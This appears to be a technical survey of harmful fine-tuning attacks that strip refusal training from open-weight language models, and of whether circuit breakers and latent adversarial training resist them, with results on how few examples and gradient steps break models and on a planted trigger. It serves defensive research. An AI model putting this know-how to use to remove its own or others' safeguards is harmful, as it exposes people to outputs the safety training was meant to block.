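# Few-step harmful fine-tuning of language models defended by circuit breakers or latent adversarial training

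## Harmful fine-tuning and the refusal training it removes

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply with them. It changes the model's weights and can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model without changing its weights. Researchers designed circuit breakers and latent adversarial training to defend against jailbreaks. How well these defenses work against someone who can change the weights is a separate question, and the answer depends on what refusal training does to the weights.

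### What refusal training does

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This objective does not teach it to decline requests, so developers train that behavior afterwards. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts it towards answers that people prefer, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that Direct Preference Optimization simplified this preference training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. "Standard refusal training" means any safety training of these kinds, supervised or preference-based, with no added defense.

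Xue and colleagues argue that refusal training teaches a model "refusal triggers", cues in the wording of the training requests, and that some of these cues are harmless in themselves. A model that links the word "kill" with refusing may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. This over-refusal suggests that refusal training partly teaches fairly shallow associations.

Some publicly released models also refuse much less often than others. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused a standard set of harmful prompts before any attack. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, refused 92 to 96% of them. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 refused only 16 to 18%, and they dropped it from the study because it had so little refusal for an attack to remove.

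Refusal training puts the tendency to refuse in the same weights the model uses for everything else, not in a separate filter. Anyone who downloads the model gets all of those weights.

### Who can change the weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for others to run and adapt. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for this kind of attack, assumes the worst case for such a model, in which the attacker can read and modify everything inside it. Because the attacker controls the fine-tuning, the developer cannot screen the training data, add a safety term to the training objective or repair the model afterwards. The developer can therefore rely only on protection trained into the model before release.

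Closed models are also exposed, but more narrowly. Some vendors privately train a model on a dataset that a customer uploads, then give the customer access to the result. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) includes this arrangement in its account of the threat. The customer can change the weights this way without seeing them, but the vendor can inspect the data, which the publisher of an open model cannot do. If a closed model's weights leak, it becomes as exposed as an open model.

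Tests that only vary the prompt cannot cover these cases. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) add that the worst behavior such tests find is only a lower bound on the worst the model is capable of. Nobody can try every prompt, since there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. They also note that Meta's reported safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks on the weights.

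An attacker with the weights, suitable data and unlimited computing power can in principle train the model to do almost anything. A defense might still make harmful fine-tuning harder, by requiring more training or data or by leaving the attacker with a worse model, but it makes little sense to expect it to make such fine-tuning impossible.

### One gradient step

Training proceeds in gradient steps, each of which is one small update of the weights. A step starts with a batch, a handful of examples that the training program processes together. In harmful fine-tuning each example is a request $x$ and a compliant answer $y$. The program runs the model on each request and records the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the request and the tokens before it. From these probabilities it computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model finds the answers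 unlikely:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $n$ for the number of examples in the batch, and $t$ runs over the tokens of an answer. Next comes the gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, a list with one entry per trainable weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The update moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

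$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. (Most language-model training uses a refinement such as Adam, which rescales each entry with running averages from earlier steps. The logic is the same.)

Nothing in these formulas is specific to harm. Supervised refusal training uses the same loss with refusals as $y$, so harmful fine-tuning is mechanically the same procedure with the opposite answers.

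A toy calculation shows why a firm refusal gives less protection than expected. Suppose that, at the first token of its answer, a model puts probability 0.98 on a token that opens a refusal and 0.02 on one that opens a compliant reply, and that the training answer begins with the compliant token. The loss at that token is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$. The model derives its probabilities from raw scores, one per token, and the slope of the loss with respect to a raw score is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the correct one. The slope is therefore $+0.98$ for the refusing token and $-0.98$ for the compliant token, so the update pushes the refusing score down and the compliant score up. For a model split evenly between the two tokens, the slopes would be only $\pm 0.5$. The push is thus stronger against a more confident refusal, and it fades only as the refusal becomes less likely.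 The calculation does not determine how many steps a real model needs, because the slopes still have to pass back through dozens of layers before they reach the weights.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. The set of changes is therefore as large as the model itself, so the method uses a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation to avoid this.

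Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Gradient steps change only $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as before until the first update.

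Matrices of 4096 by 4096 are common in models with around eight billion weights. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries of such a matrix. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% as many.

LoRA can still alter any entry of $W$, because $BA$ is a 4096 by 4096 matrix. But the change that $BA$ makes to the layer's output is always a combination of the same 16 columns of $B$. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few such directions, and they found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

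There is some evidence that undoing refusals can be a similarly simple change. When Lee and colleagues deleted the two strongest directions from the updates produced by short LoRA attacks on four models, refusal returned to between 0.76 and 1.00. But after a longer training run on Llama-3.1-8B, the same repair recovered only about a third of the original refusal, so the damage is not always confined to so few directions.

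LoRA lets people with less hardware mount an attack, because it reduces the memory needed for training. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report that it cut this memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and that in one configuration it shrank the file of trained changes from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ once, which gives a model with the same shape and speed as the original.

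### Scoring compliance

To test whether an attack worked, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and have a judge, usually another program, score the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that the model answers, according to the judge. It depends a good deal on how the researchers collect the answers and which judge they use.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many attempts are allowed per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a common form of ASR counts a request as answered if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. They also gave 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a model with ordinary refusal training.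 The ASR was zero with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, a fairly strict judge found a success for half of the requests. The 50% figure is unreliable because some of the sampled answers were incoherent or off topic, and picking the best of 100 magnifies a judge's mistakes. The result is still consistent with refusal training making compliance unlikely but not impossible.

The crudest judge is a keyword search, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and so overrates useless answers. In the same study, translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% by keyword search and 2.7% by a judge that assessed content. Of 50 final answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

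Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score to deal with this. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}-2}{8}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A compliant answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. An answer that refuses nothing but has no content gets 1 and 1, hence a score of zero, the same as a refusal.

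Souly and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human ratings on 1,361 answers, using the median rating from five labelers. On a 0-to-1 scale, keyword matching overestimated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.012. Keyword matching's ranking of the attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (rank correlation −0.394). Their explanation is that the prompts that best break down refusals also tend to degrade the model's answers.

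A lower refusal rate after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean more harmful answers. Lee and colleagues checked 91,090 answers for explicit refusals and also classified them as safe or unsafe with Llama-Guard. The two methods gave conflicting results for 9,653 answers, 92% of which contained no recognizable refusal but were rated safe.

StrongREJECT can give a high score to an answer that is specific and convincing but wrong. Hossain and colleagues searched for the fine-tuning run that would push the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as high as possible. With no other constraint, the winning run cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Such a model scores as dangerous but would probably be of little help to anyone. Their main results therefore apply a utility bound, admitting only attacks that leave the model with at least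 90% of its original MMLU-Pro accuracy. Scores also depend on the StrongREJECT judge. Averaged over malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.85 when GPT-4o mini applies the rubric and 0.76 with a smaller model trained to imitate it, so small differences between papers deserve little weight.

### From ten examples to the present question

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on ten harmful examples. The share of test requests whose responses received the worst harmfulness rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's deployed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2-7b-Chat after five gradient steps.

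Newer models are also vulnerable. Lee and colleagues found that a hundred harmful examples reduced refusal from 0.91–1.00 to 0.00–0.06 across six models from four families. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, and the most effective attack within the utility bound reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on every model. Larger models were no more resistant in their smaller trial, where harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83. *RefusalGuard* (2026) still uses a ten-example harmful fine-tune as its stress test.

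More recently, Lee and colleagues studied what the attack destroys. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the original model's activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text. Without retraining, the classifier still separated the prompts in the attacked models, with scores between 0.75 and 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Copying the original model's activations into the attacked model at a single, sufficiently deep layer restored refusals. The distinction between harmful and harmless may owe little to refusal training, though, because base models without that training separated the prompts almost as well. Plausibly, models learn the distinction in pre-training, refusal training links it to refusing, and harmful fine-tuning breaks that link.

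A defense that changes more of the model than its refusals might be harder to undo. Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their original directions. Latent adversarial training trains the model to behave safely while an adversary perturbs its activations. Che and colleagues count both among the state-of-the-art methods for making open-weight models resist jailbreaks, but neither method trains against an adversary who updates the weights. Do these defenses, built against harmful prompts, also make harmful fine-tuning harder, and by enough to matter compared with standard refusal training?

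## How representation rerouting and latent adversarial training change a model

Representation rerouting (RR) and latent adversarial training (LAT) both work on a model's activations. For every token of a text, each layer of a language model takes in a vector, modifies it and passes it to the next layer. This vector is the activation at that layer, and in a model with around eight billion weights it usually has 4096 entries. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last activation. The loss in standard refusal training depends only on those probabilities, so any internal change that makes refusals more likely reduces it. RR instead computes a loss from the activations themselves, while LAT perturbs the activations during training.

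### The two data sets

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that refusal training leaves a model's ability to write harmful text intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use it. They aimed to disrupt the activations that accompany harmful text, regardless of the prompt. If this works, developers don't have to anticipate each new jailbreak.

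RR needs two sets of text. The harmful set, called the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests with answers that comply. An uncensored language model wrote short examples across many categories, and any whose wording came too close to the test requests were discarded. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and a dataset that tests for exaggerated refusal.

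Models that already refuse well are harder to train this way, because a harmful request leads them toward a refusal and their activations may not be the ones that go with harmful output. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues included harmful answers with the request removed, which lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not weaken the model's existing refusal behavior. Leaving those refusals out lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but the model lost some general ability.

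### The rerouting loss and the retain loss

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both copies on the same text. Write $h$ for an activation in the frozen copy and $h'$ for the activation at the same layer and token in the copy under training. On the harmful set, the loss is the positive part of the cosine between them:

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right)$$

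On the retain set, it is the distance between them:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

Suppose activations have only two entries and the original activation on some harmful text is $(1,0)$. If training moves it to $(0.6,0.8)$, which also has length 1, the cosine is $1\times0.6+0\times0.8=0.6$, so the rerouting loss is 0.6. At $(0,1)$ the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 at $(-0.6,0.8)$, because negative cosines are set to 0. Without that cut-off, training would keep pushing the activation towards $(-1,0)$, the original with its sign flipped.

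The retain loss is stricter because it is zero only when an activation on harmless text does not change at all. If the activation moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$, the loss is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.8^2}\approx0.89$.

The rerouting loss is the same for $(0,1)$ and $(0,50)$ because the cosine ignores length, and Zou and colleagues observed that the activations often grew dramatically longer once rerouting set in. With 4096 entries, there are also 4095 independent directions at right angles to the original, and the loss is the same for all of them. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rerouting loss does not draw the new harmful activations together or separate them from the harmless ones, and proposes a loss that does both.

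Zou and colleagues also tried an older method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes activations on unwanted text towards a fixed random vector. On Llama-3 this training failed to converge. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 it gave a lower ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but a worse score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (7.1 against 7.5). The argument for the cosine loss is therefore partly that it trains more reliably and preserves more ability, since RMU protected Mistral better.

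### Schedule, layers and adapter

At step $t$ of $T$, the full loss is

$$L=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha=10$ and $T=150$. The weight on the rerouting term starts at about 10 and falls to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain term rises from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early training therefore displaces harmful activations with little penalty for changing harmless ones. Later steps put more weight on keeping harmless activations in place but continue to reroute harmful ones.

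"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" applied the rerouting loss only at layers 10 and 20, and trained LoRA adapters on all the linear layers in transformer layers 0 through 20. It reports that the adapters made training more stable and preserved ability better than changing the weights directly. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. The developer can merge the adapters into the weight matrices before release, so an attacker has no separate safety component to delete.

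### What a rerouted model writes

A Llama-3 model with RR can still refuse a plain harmful request normally, because the retain set included refusals. The rerouting matters when an attack gets past that refusal. Zou and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the model begins to comply, then produces meaningless text before giving any useful information.

They also looked at the activations during a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. On Llama-3, the cosine similarity to the original activations changed sharply from layer 10 onwards while the model was still processing those words, but did not change substantially at layer 5. When they disguised a key word in the opening given to Mistral, the shift came only after the model had started writing.

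If a model has only standard refusal training, harmful fine-tuning may need to change little more than its predictions for the first few tokens, because the model can still continue a harmful answer fluently. A rerouted model should also assign low probability to many of the later tokens, so fine-tuning has more to change. But the high loss at those tokens also produces a larger gradient, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would take more steps.

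### The 2024 results and a later retest

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own automated judge. RR lowered the average ASR across plain requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. On Llama-3, the ASR of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's general ability hardly changed (its MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00), but it refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. RR models trained on only one category of harm resisted requests from that category best, so the protection depends on how well the harmful training set covers what an attacker asks for.

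Some of these attacks manipulated more than the wording of the prompt. The input-embedding attack, for example, directly optimizes the vectors that enter the first layer. RR lowered its success rate on Llama-3 from 80.4% to 9.6%. Simko and colleagues later used a similar attack on the published model. They tried six settings on each of 41 requests and counted only the most harmful result per request. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests according to the HarmBench judge and 29% according to a judge based on StrongREJECT.

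They attribute this kind of gap to the HarmBench judge, which tends to label an answer harmful because of its opening, even if the rest is nonsense. Rerouted models produce such answers, so the lower figure is probably the better measure of usable answers. It is still well above what we would expect from the 2024 test. Part of the increase comes from taking the best of six attempts.

### The objective of latent adversarial training

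Adversarial training is an older idea. The developer searches for a small change to the input that makes the model fail, trains the model to behave correctly despite it, and repeats. LAT moves the change from the input to the activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model in two at some layer, with $f_\theta$ for the layers up to it and $g_\theta$ for the rest, and write the objective as

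$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for a perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the desired answer $y_i$ as unlikely as possible. The "adversary" is just this search, which uses projected gradient descent: it takes several small steps and shrinks $\delta_i$ back whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. The outer part then holds $\delta_i$ fixed and updates $\theta$ so that the desired answer becomes likely again with the perturbation in place. Each new batch gets new perturbations.

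A small calculation shows what this adds to refusal training. Suppose the activation on a harmful request is $(1,0.5)$, and the upper layers turn an activation $(h_1,h_2)$ into a score $s=3h_1+4h_2$ and refuse with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score is then 5 and the probability of refusal is 0.993. The refusal loss is only 0.007, so further refusal training would hardly change the model.

But the activation is only one unit from the line where $s=0$, beyond which the model is more likely to comply than refuse. If $\epsilon=1.2$, the inner search can move the activation to $(0.28,-0.46)$. The score drops to $-1$, the probability of refusal drops to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is now about a hundred times larger than before, which gives the outer update a larger gradient. If training eventually moves the unperturbed activation to $(2,1)$,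 two units from the line, the worst perturbation of length 1.2 still leaves a score of 4 and a refusal probability of 0.98. LAT therefore trains the model both to refuse and to keep a margin between its activations and the line.

Casper and colleagues intended LAT to protect models against failures that developers had not foreseen, rather than against attackers with access to the activations. They reasoned that a failure might be hard to find by searching through prompts but easier to find by searching through activations. Some of the training may be wasted, because no real prompt could produce some of the perturbed activations. In their tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, LAT at a well-chosen layer usually gave a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance than perturbing the input. They also report that some configurations of LAT made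 a language model with a planted trigger more susceptible to that trigger.

### The targeted version

The inner search above pushes the model away from the desired answer without specifying where it should end up. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. Each of their training examples has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y^{h}$ and a safe answer $y^{s}$, which is a refusal. The inner search minimizes

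$$L_{\text{attack}}(\delta)=-\log P_\theta(y^{h}\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y^{s}\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

so it looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The outer update minimizes the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

$$L_{\text{defense}}(\theta)=-\log P_\theta(y^{s}\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y^{h}\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

A third term keeps the model useful. For Llama-3, it penalizes any difference between the model's probabilities and the original model's on ordinary conversations, and it involves no perturbation.

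Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. They perturbed activations only at the tokens of the request, because the search for perturbations and the defense train on different answers. They chose the limit $\epsilon$ by trial and found that the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation all made a considerable difference. A limit that is too small would leave the model much as it was after refusal training.

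The main jailbreak experiment combined refusal training, adversarial training on the input vectors, and targeted LAT. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of prefilling fell from 0.488 to 0.068, and that of GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that breaks the refusal, fell from 0.197 to 0.009. Refusal training alone achieved much of this, lowering the rates to 0.135 and 0.039. The rest came from adding LAT and input-vector training, which the Llama-3 experiment did not test separately. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly from 0.638 to 0.613 with the full combination, but did not change with refusal training alone. Sheshadri and colleagues could still break the defended model with a handwritten prompt that presented a harmful question as curiosity about history.

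The target seems to matter. An untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most of the attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

Compared with refusal training, LAT took about nine times as much computation here, while R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG prompts, took more than 6,500 times as much. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce computation further with an alternative to adversarially training all the weights. For the attack, it uses a surrogate that keeps only the most important neurons.

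### Combining the two defenses

RR and LAT are easy to combine because RR defines what should happen to activations on harmful text, and LAT defines the conditions under which training takes place. The inner search finds a perturbation that makes harmful text likely, and the outer update applies a rerouting loss instead of a refusal loss while the perturbation is present. Sheshadri and colleagues had already built such a hybrid with RMU, a relative of RR that uses a random vector. They got the best results by perturbing the activations just before the layer where RMU acts. Perturbations in earlier layers needed a smaller size limit, because otherwise the adversary kept the defense from learning anything.

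In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined RR with LAT to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the RR adapters at six layers, from 5 to 30, and placed adversaries at the same layers, with four search steps per weight update. The combination performed about as well overall as RR alone, though it tended to resist some prompt-based attacks more strongly.

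Simko and colleagues arrived at a similar design from a concern they shared with Zou and colleagues, that harmful requests to a well-trained model mostly elicit refusals. They inserted a small attack module at a randomly chosen layer, trained it to bring out harmful answers, and collected the harmful activations for their own rerouting-style loss while the module was active. Against the embedding attack described earlier, adding the module lowered the ASR from 12.2% to 4.9% by the StrongREJECT-based judge. With 41 requests, successes fell from five to two by that judge, but by the HarmBench judge they rose from 27 to 31, so the evidence that a combination works better than its parts is thin.

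### What the objectives leave out

A training objective that directly targets harmful fine-tuning would need a term that measures the model's behavior after an attacker's gradient steps change its weights.

RR has no such term. In both the rerouting and retain losses, $h$ comes from the frozen original model and $h'$ from the defended model at its current weights. The coefficients of the two losses depend only on the step number. In the two-dimensional example, an activation at $(0,1)$ has zero rerouting loss however much the weights would have to change to bring it back to $(1,0)$. Subtracting each adapter's $BA$ from its matrix restores the original model exactly, and this subtraction is a low-rank change of the kind a LoRA attack can make. However, an attacker who has only the merged weights does not know $BA$, and gradient steps on harmful examples won't necessarily recover the original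 weights.

The attacker in LAT can change only the perturbation $\delta$, which has a maximum length, applies to one example and is discarded after the update. In the earlier calculation, a perturbation of length 1.2 could not push the defended activation $(2,1)$ across the line. Fine-tuning, however, can move the line. If it changed the upper layers' score from $3h_1+4h_2$ to $-3h_1-4h_2$, the unchanged activation's score would go from 10 to $-10$. The benign term does not protect against this either, because it measures only the unperturbed model's behavior on ordinary text.

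The two kinds of attack still overlap somewhat. Changing the weights of the lower layers shifts the activations that reach the upper ones. If the shift on a harmful request is shorter than $\epsilon$ and the upper layers stay the same, LAT has trained the model against disturbances at least that large, provided that its search came close to the worst case. LAT might therefore slow down the first few gradient steps, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it made removed knowledge somewhat harder to relearn. But fine-tuning can also change the upper layers. It affects the answer's tokens, which targeted LAT leaves unperturbed, and its effects build up over the steps with no limit on their total size. TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, accordingly supports attacks on activations and attacks on weights as separate kinds of tampering.

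*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. Unlike representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, TAR computes its safety loss at $\text{attack}(\theta)$, the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack.

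## How the cost of a fine-tuning attack is counted

To show that a defense makes harmful fine-tuning harder, researchers need to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to break a model. Different papers measure this in gradient steps, harmful examples, total examples processed or computation. Converting between these units requires more details about the training run, and two attacks can rank differently depending on the unit.

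### Steps, examples, tokens and compute

An attacker who takes $s$ gradient steps with batches of $b$ examples trains the model on $sb$ examples, counting repeats. If the dataset has $N$ distinct examples, that is $sb/N$ epochs, or passes through the data. At a batch size of 8, 20 steps use 160 examples. At a batch size of 64, two steps use 128 and three use 192. A model reported to break after 20 steps may therefore have been trained on about as many examples as one reported to break after three.

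A step count means little without the batch size and the learning rate. Two runs on the same number of examples are not equivalent if their batch sizes differ. A gradient averaged over 64 examples is more accurate than one averaged over 8, but the weights still move only once per step. With Adam, a step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient, so 20 steps at batch size 8 can move a weight about eight times as far as the 2.5 steps that the same examples provide at batch size 64. For the same reason, ten steps can move a model as far as a hundred steps at a tenth of the learning rate.

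The number of distinct examples matters most to an attacker who has to collect or write them. It can be much smaller than the number the model sees in training, which includes repeats. The 2023 attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat used ten examples and five steps, so the model may have seen up to 50.

Compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. A common rule of thumb for full fine-tuning is six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By this rule, 160 examples of a given length require the same compute at either batch size, even though the step counts differ by a factor of eight. The number of tokens can also determine the price, because some vendors of closed models charge for fine-tuning by the token (Rosati et al., *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, 2024).

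Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated the compute for several attacks. One went through 1,000 examples once at a batch size of 4, which is 250 steps. Another went through 100 examples 25 times at a batch size of 64, which is about 50 steps. The second attack looks cheaper by distinct examples and by steps, but it needed nearly five times as much compute. They also ran six attacks of 1,000 steps each, and the compute ranged from $4.4\times10^{17}$ to $2.5\times10^{18}$ operations. (These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the profiling tool leaves out some operations.)

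### Onset

The onset of an attack is the first measured step at which compliance reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$t_\tau=\min\{t:\ \text{compliance}_t\ge\tau\}$$

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) use this quantity in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* because enough harmful training breaks any small open-weight model. They test the model on 60 harmful requests after every five steps and set $\tau$ at 0.8, so onset is the first test at which a judge counts at least 48 answers as compliant.

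The choice of threshold can change which model looks more resistant. For example, model A's compliance at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 might be 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, and model B's 0.05, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, B looks more resistant, because it reaches the threshold at step 15 and A at step 10. With a threshold of 0.8, A looks more resistant, because it reaches the threshold at step 20 and B at step 15. Rosati and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold, the harmfulness of the original model before any attack, which both models would probably exceed by step 5.

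The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precise an onset can be. With a test every five steps, an onset of 10 means that the model crossed the threshold somewhere between steps 6 and 10, assuming its compliance kept rising. An onset of 5 could mean any step from 1 to 5. If a defended model has an onset of 10 and an undefended one has an onset of 5, the measured ratio is 2, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 (6 against 5) to 10 (10 against 1). Sampling error adds some noise too. With 60 test requests, it is about five percentage points near 80% compliance, and a model that complies with 47 requests instead of 48 gets an onset at least five steps later.

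If a model is still refusing when a test ends at step 16, we know only that its onset is later than step 16. This is evidence that the defense delayed onset by a factor of more than 1.6 if the undefended model breaks at step 10, but it is no evidence of a delay if the undefended model breaks at step 25. Researchers who count such a run as 16 in an average will understate the onset. They also can't assume that a 16-step run matches the first 16 steps of a longer one, because many training programs lower the learning rate towards zero as the planned end approaches.

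### Onset in models without an added defense

Jiang and colleagues measured onset under full fine-tuning for three small instruction-tuned models, with a batch size of 4 and three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. They repeated the attack with harmful examples from a different source. The table gives the mean onset at 80% compliance, in steps, with the number of examples seen in brackets.

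| Model | First data source | Second data source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 (40) | 20.0 (80) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7 (67) | 11.7 (47) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 25.0 (100) | 18.3 (73) |

These figures are the closest thing we have to a baseline for standard refusal training, but they depend heavily on the data. Gemma is the first model to break with one data source and the last with the other, and its onset doubles. A defense that doubles the onset would have an effect no larger than this change of data, so a comparison of defended and undefended models needs to use the same attack data for both. The models are also smaller than the 7B and 8B models in most work on circuit breakers and LAT, so we should not expect an undefended Llama-3-8B to break at exactly step 17.

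The same experiment included models that Jiang and colleagues had deliberately made fragile, which they call "dissociated" models. They trained each one to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when they added a fixed vector to its activations at one middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation at that layer. Adding it raised compliance to between 0.83 and 0.96, whereas the original models stayed at 0.17 or below.

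With the first data source, all three dissociated models broke by step 5 in every seed. With the second, Llama and Qwen again broke by step 5, and Gemma broke at step 13.3 on average. Before the attack, the dissociated models had complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the original models, so a low ASR before fine-tuning is poor evidence of a late onset. The dissociated models may have broken early because their training had already made compliant answers likely after a small shift in activations, so harmful fine-tuning only had to produce a similar shift.

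This is roughly LAT in reverse. The result makes it more plausible that the margin LAT creates also affects onset. But the models had learned to comply under a particular perturbation, and the result doesn't show that a wider margin than usual would delay onset by much.

Jiang and colleagues also perturbed the activations of a public Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained with RR, and it complied with none of 60 harmful requests. The ordinary version also rarely complied, at most 8% of the time under perturbations aimed at breaking it. They did not measure how soon harmful fine-tuning breaks either model.

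Lee and colleagues instead varied the number of distinct harmful examples, from 5 to 100. They used LoRA with a batch size of 4 and went through the data three times. If the training program keeps the last, incomplete batch of each pass, training on 5 examples takes 6 steps and processes 15 examples, counting repeats. Training on 100 examples takes 75 steps and processes 300.

An attack counted as successful when refusal fell to 0.20 or below. Five examples were enough for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat in all three seeds. Ten examples were not enough for Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but 25 were. For Qwen2.5-14B, ten were enough in two of three seeds. Ten were also enough for OLMo-2-13B in all three seeds of the main experiment, but in a separate set of training runs neither five nor ten were enough. The number of examples needed can therefore change between repetitions of nominally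 the same attack.

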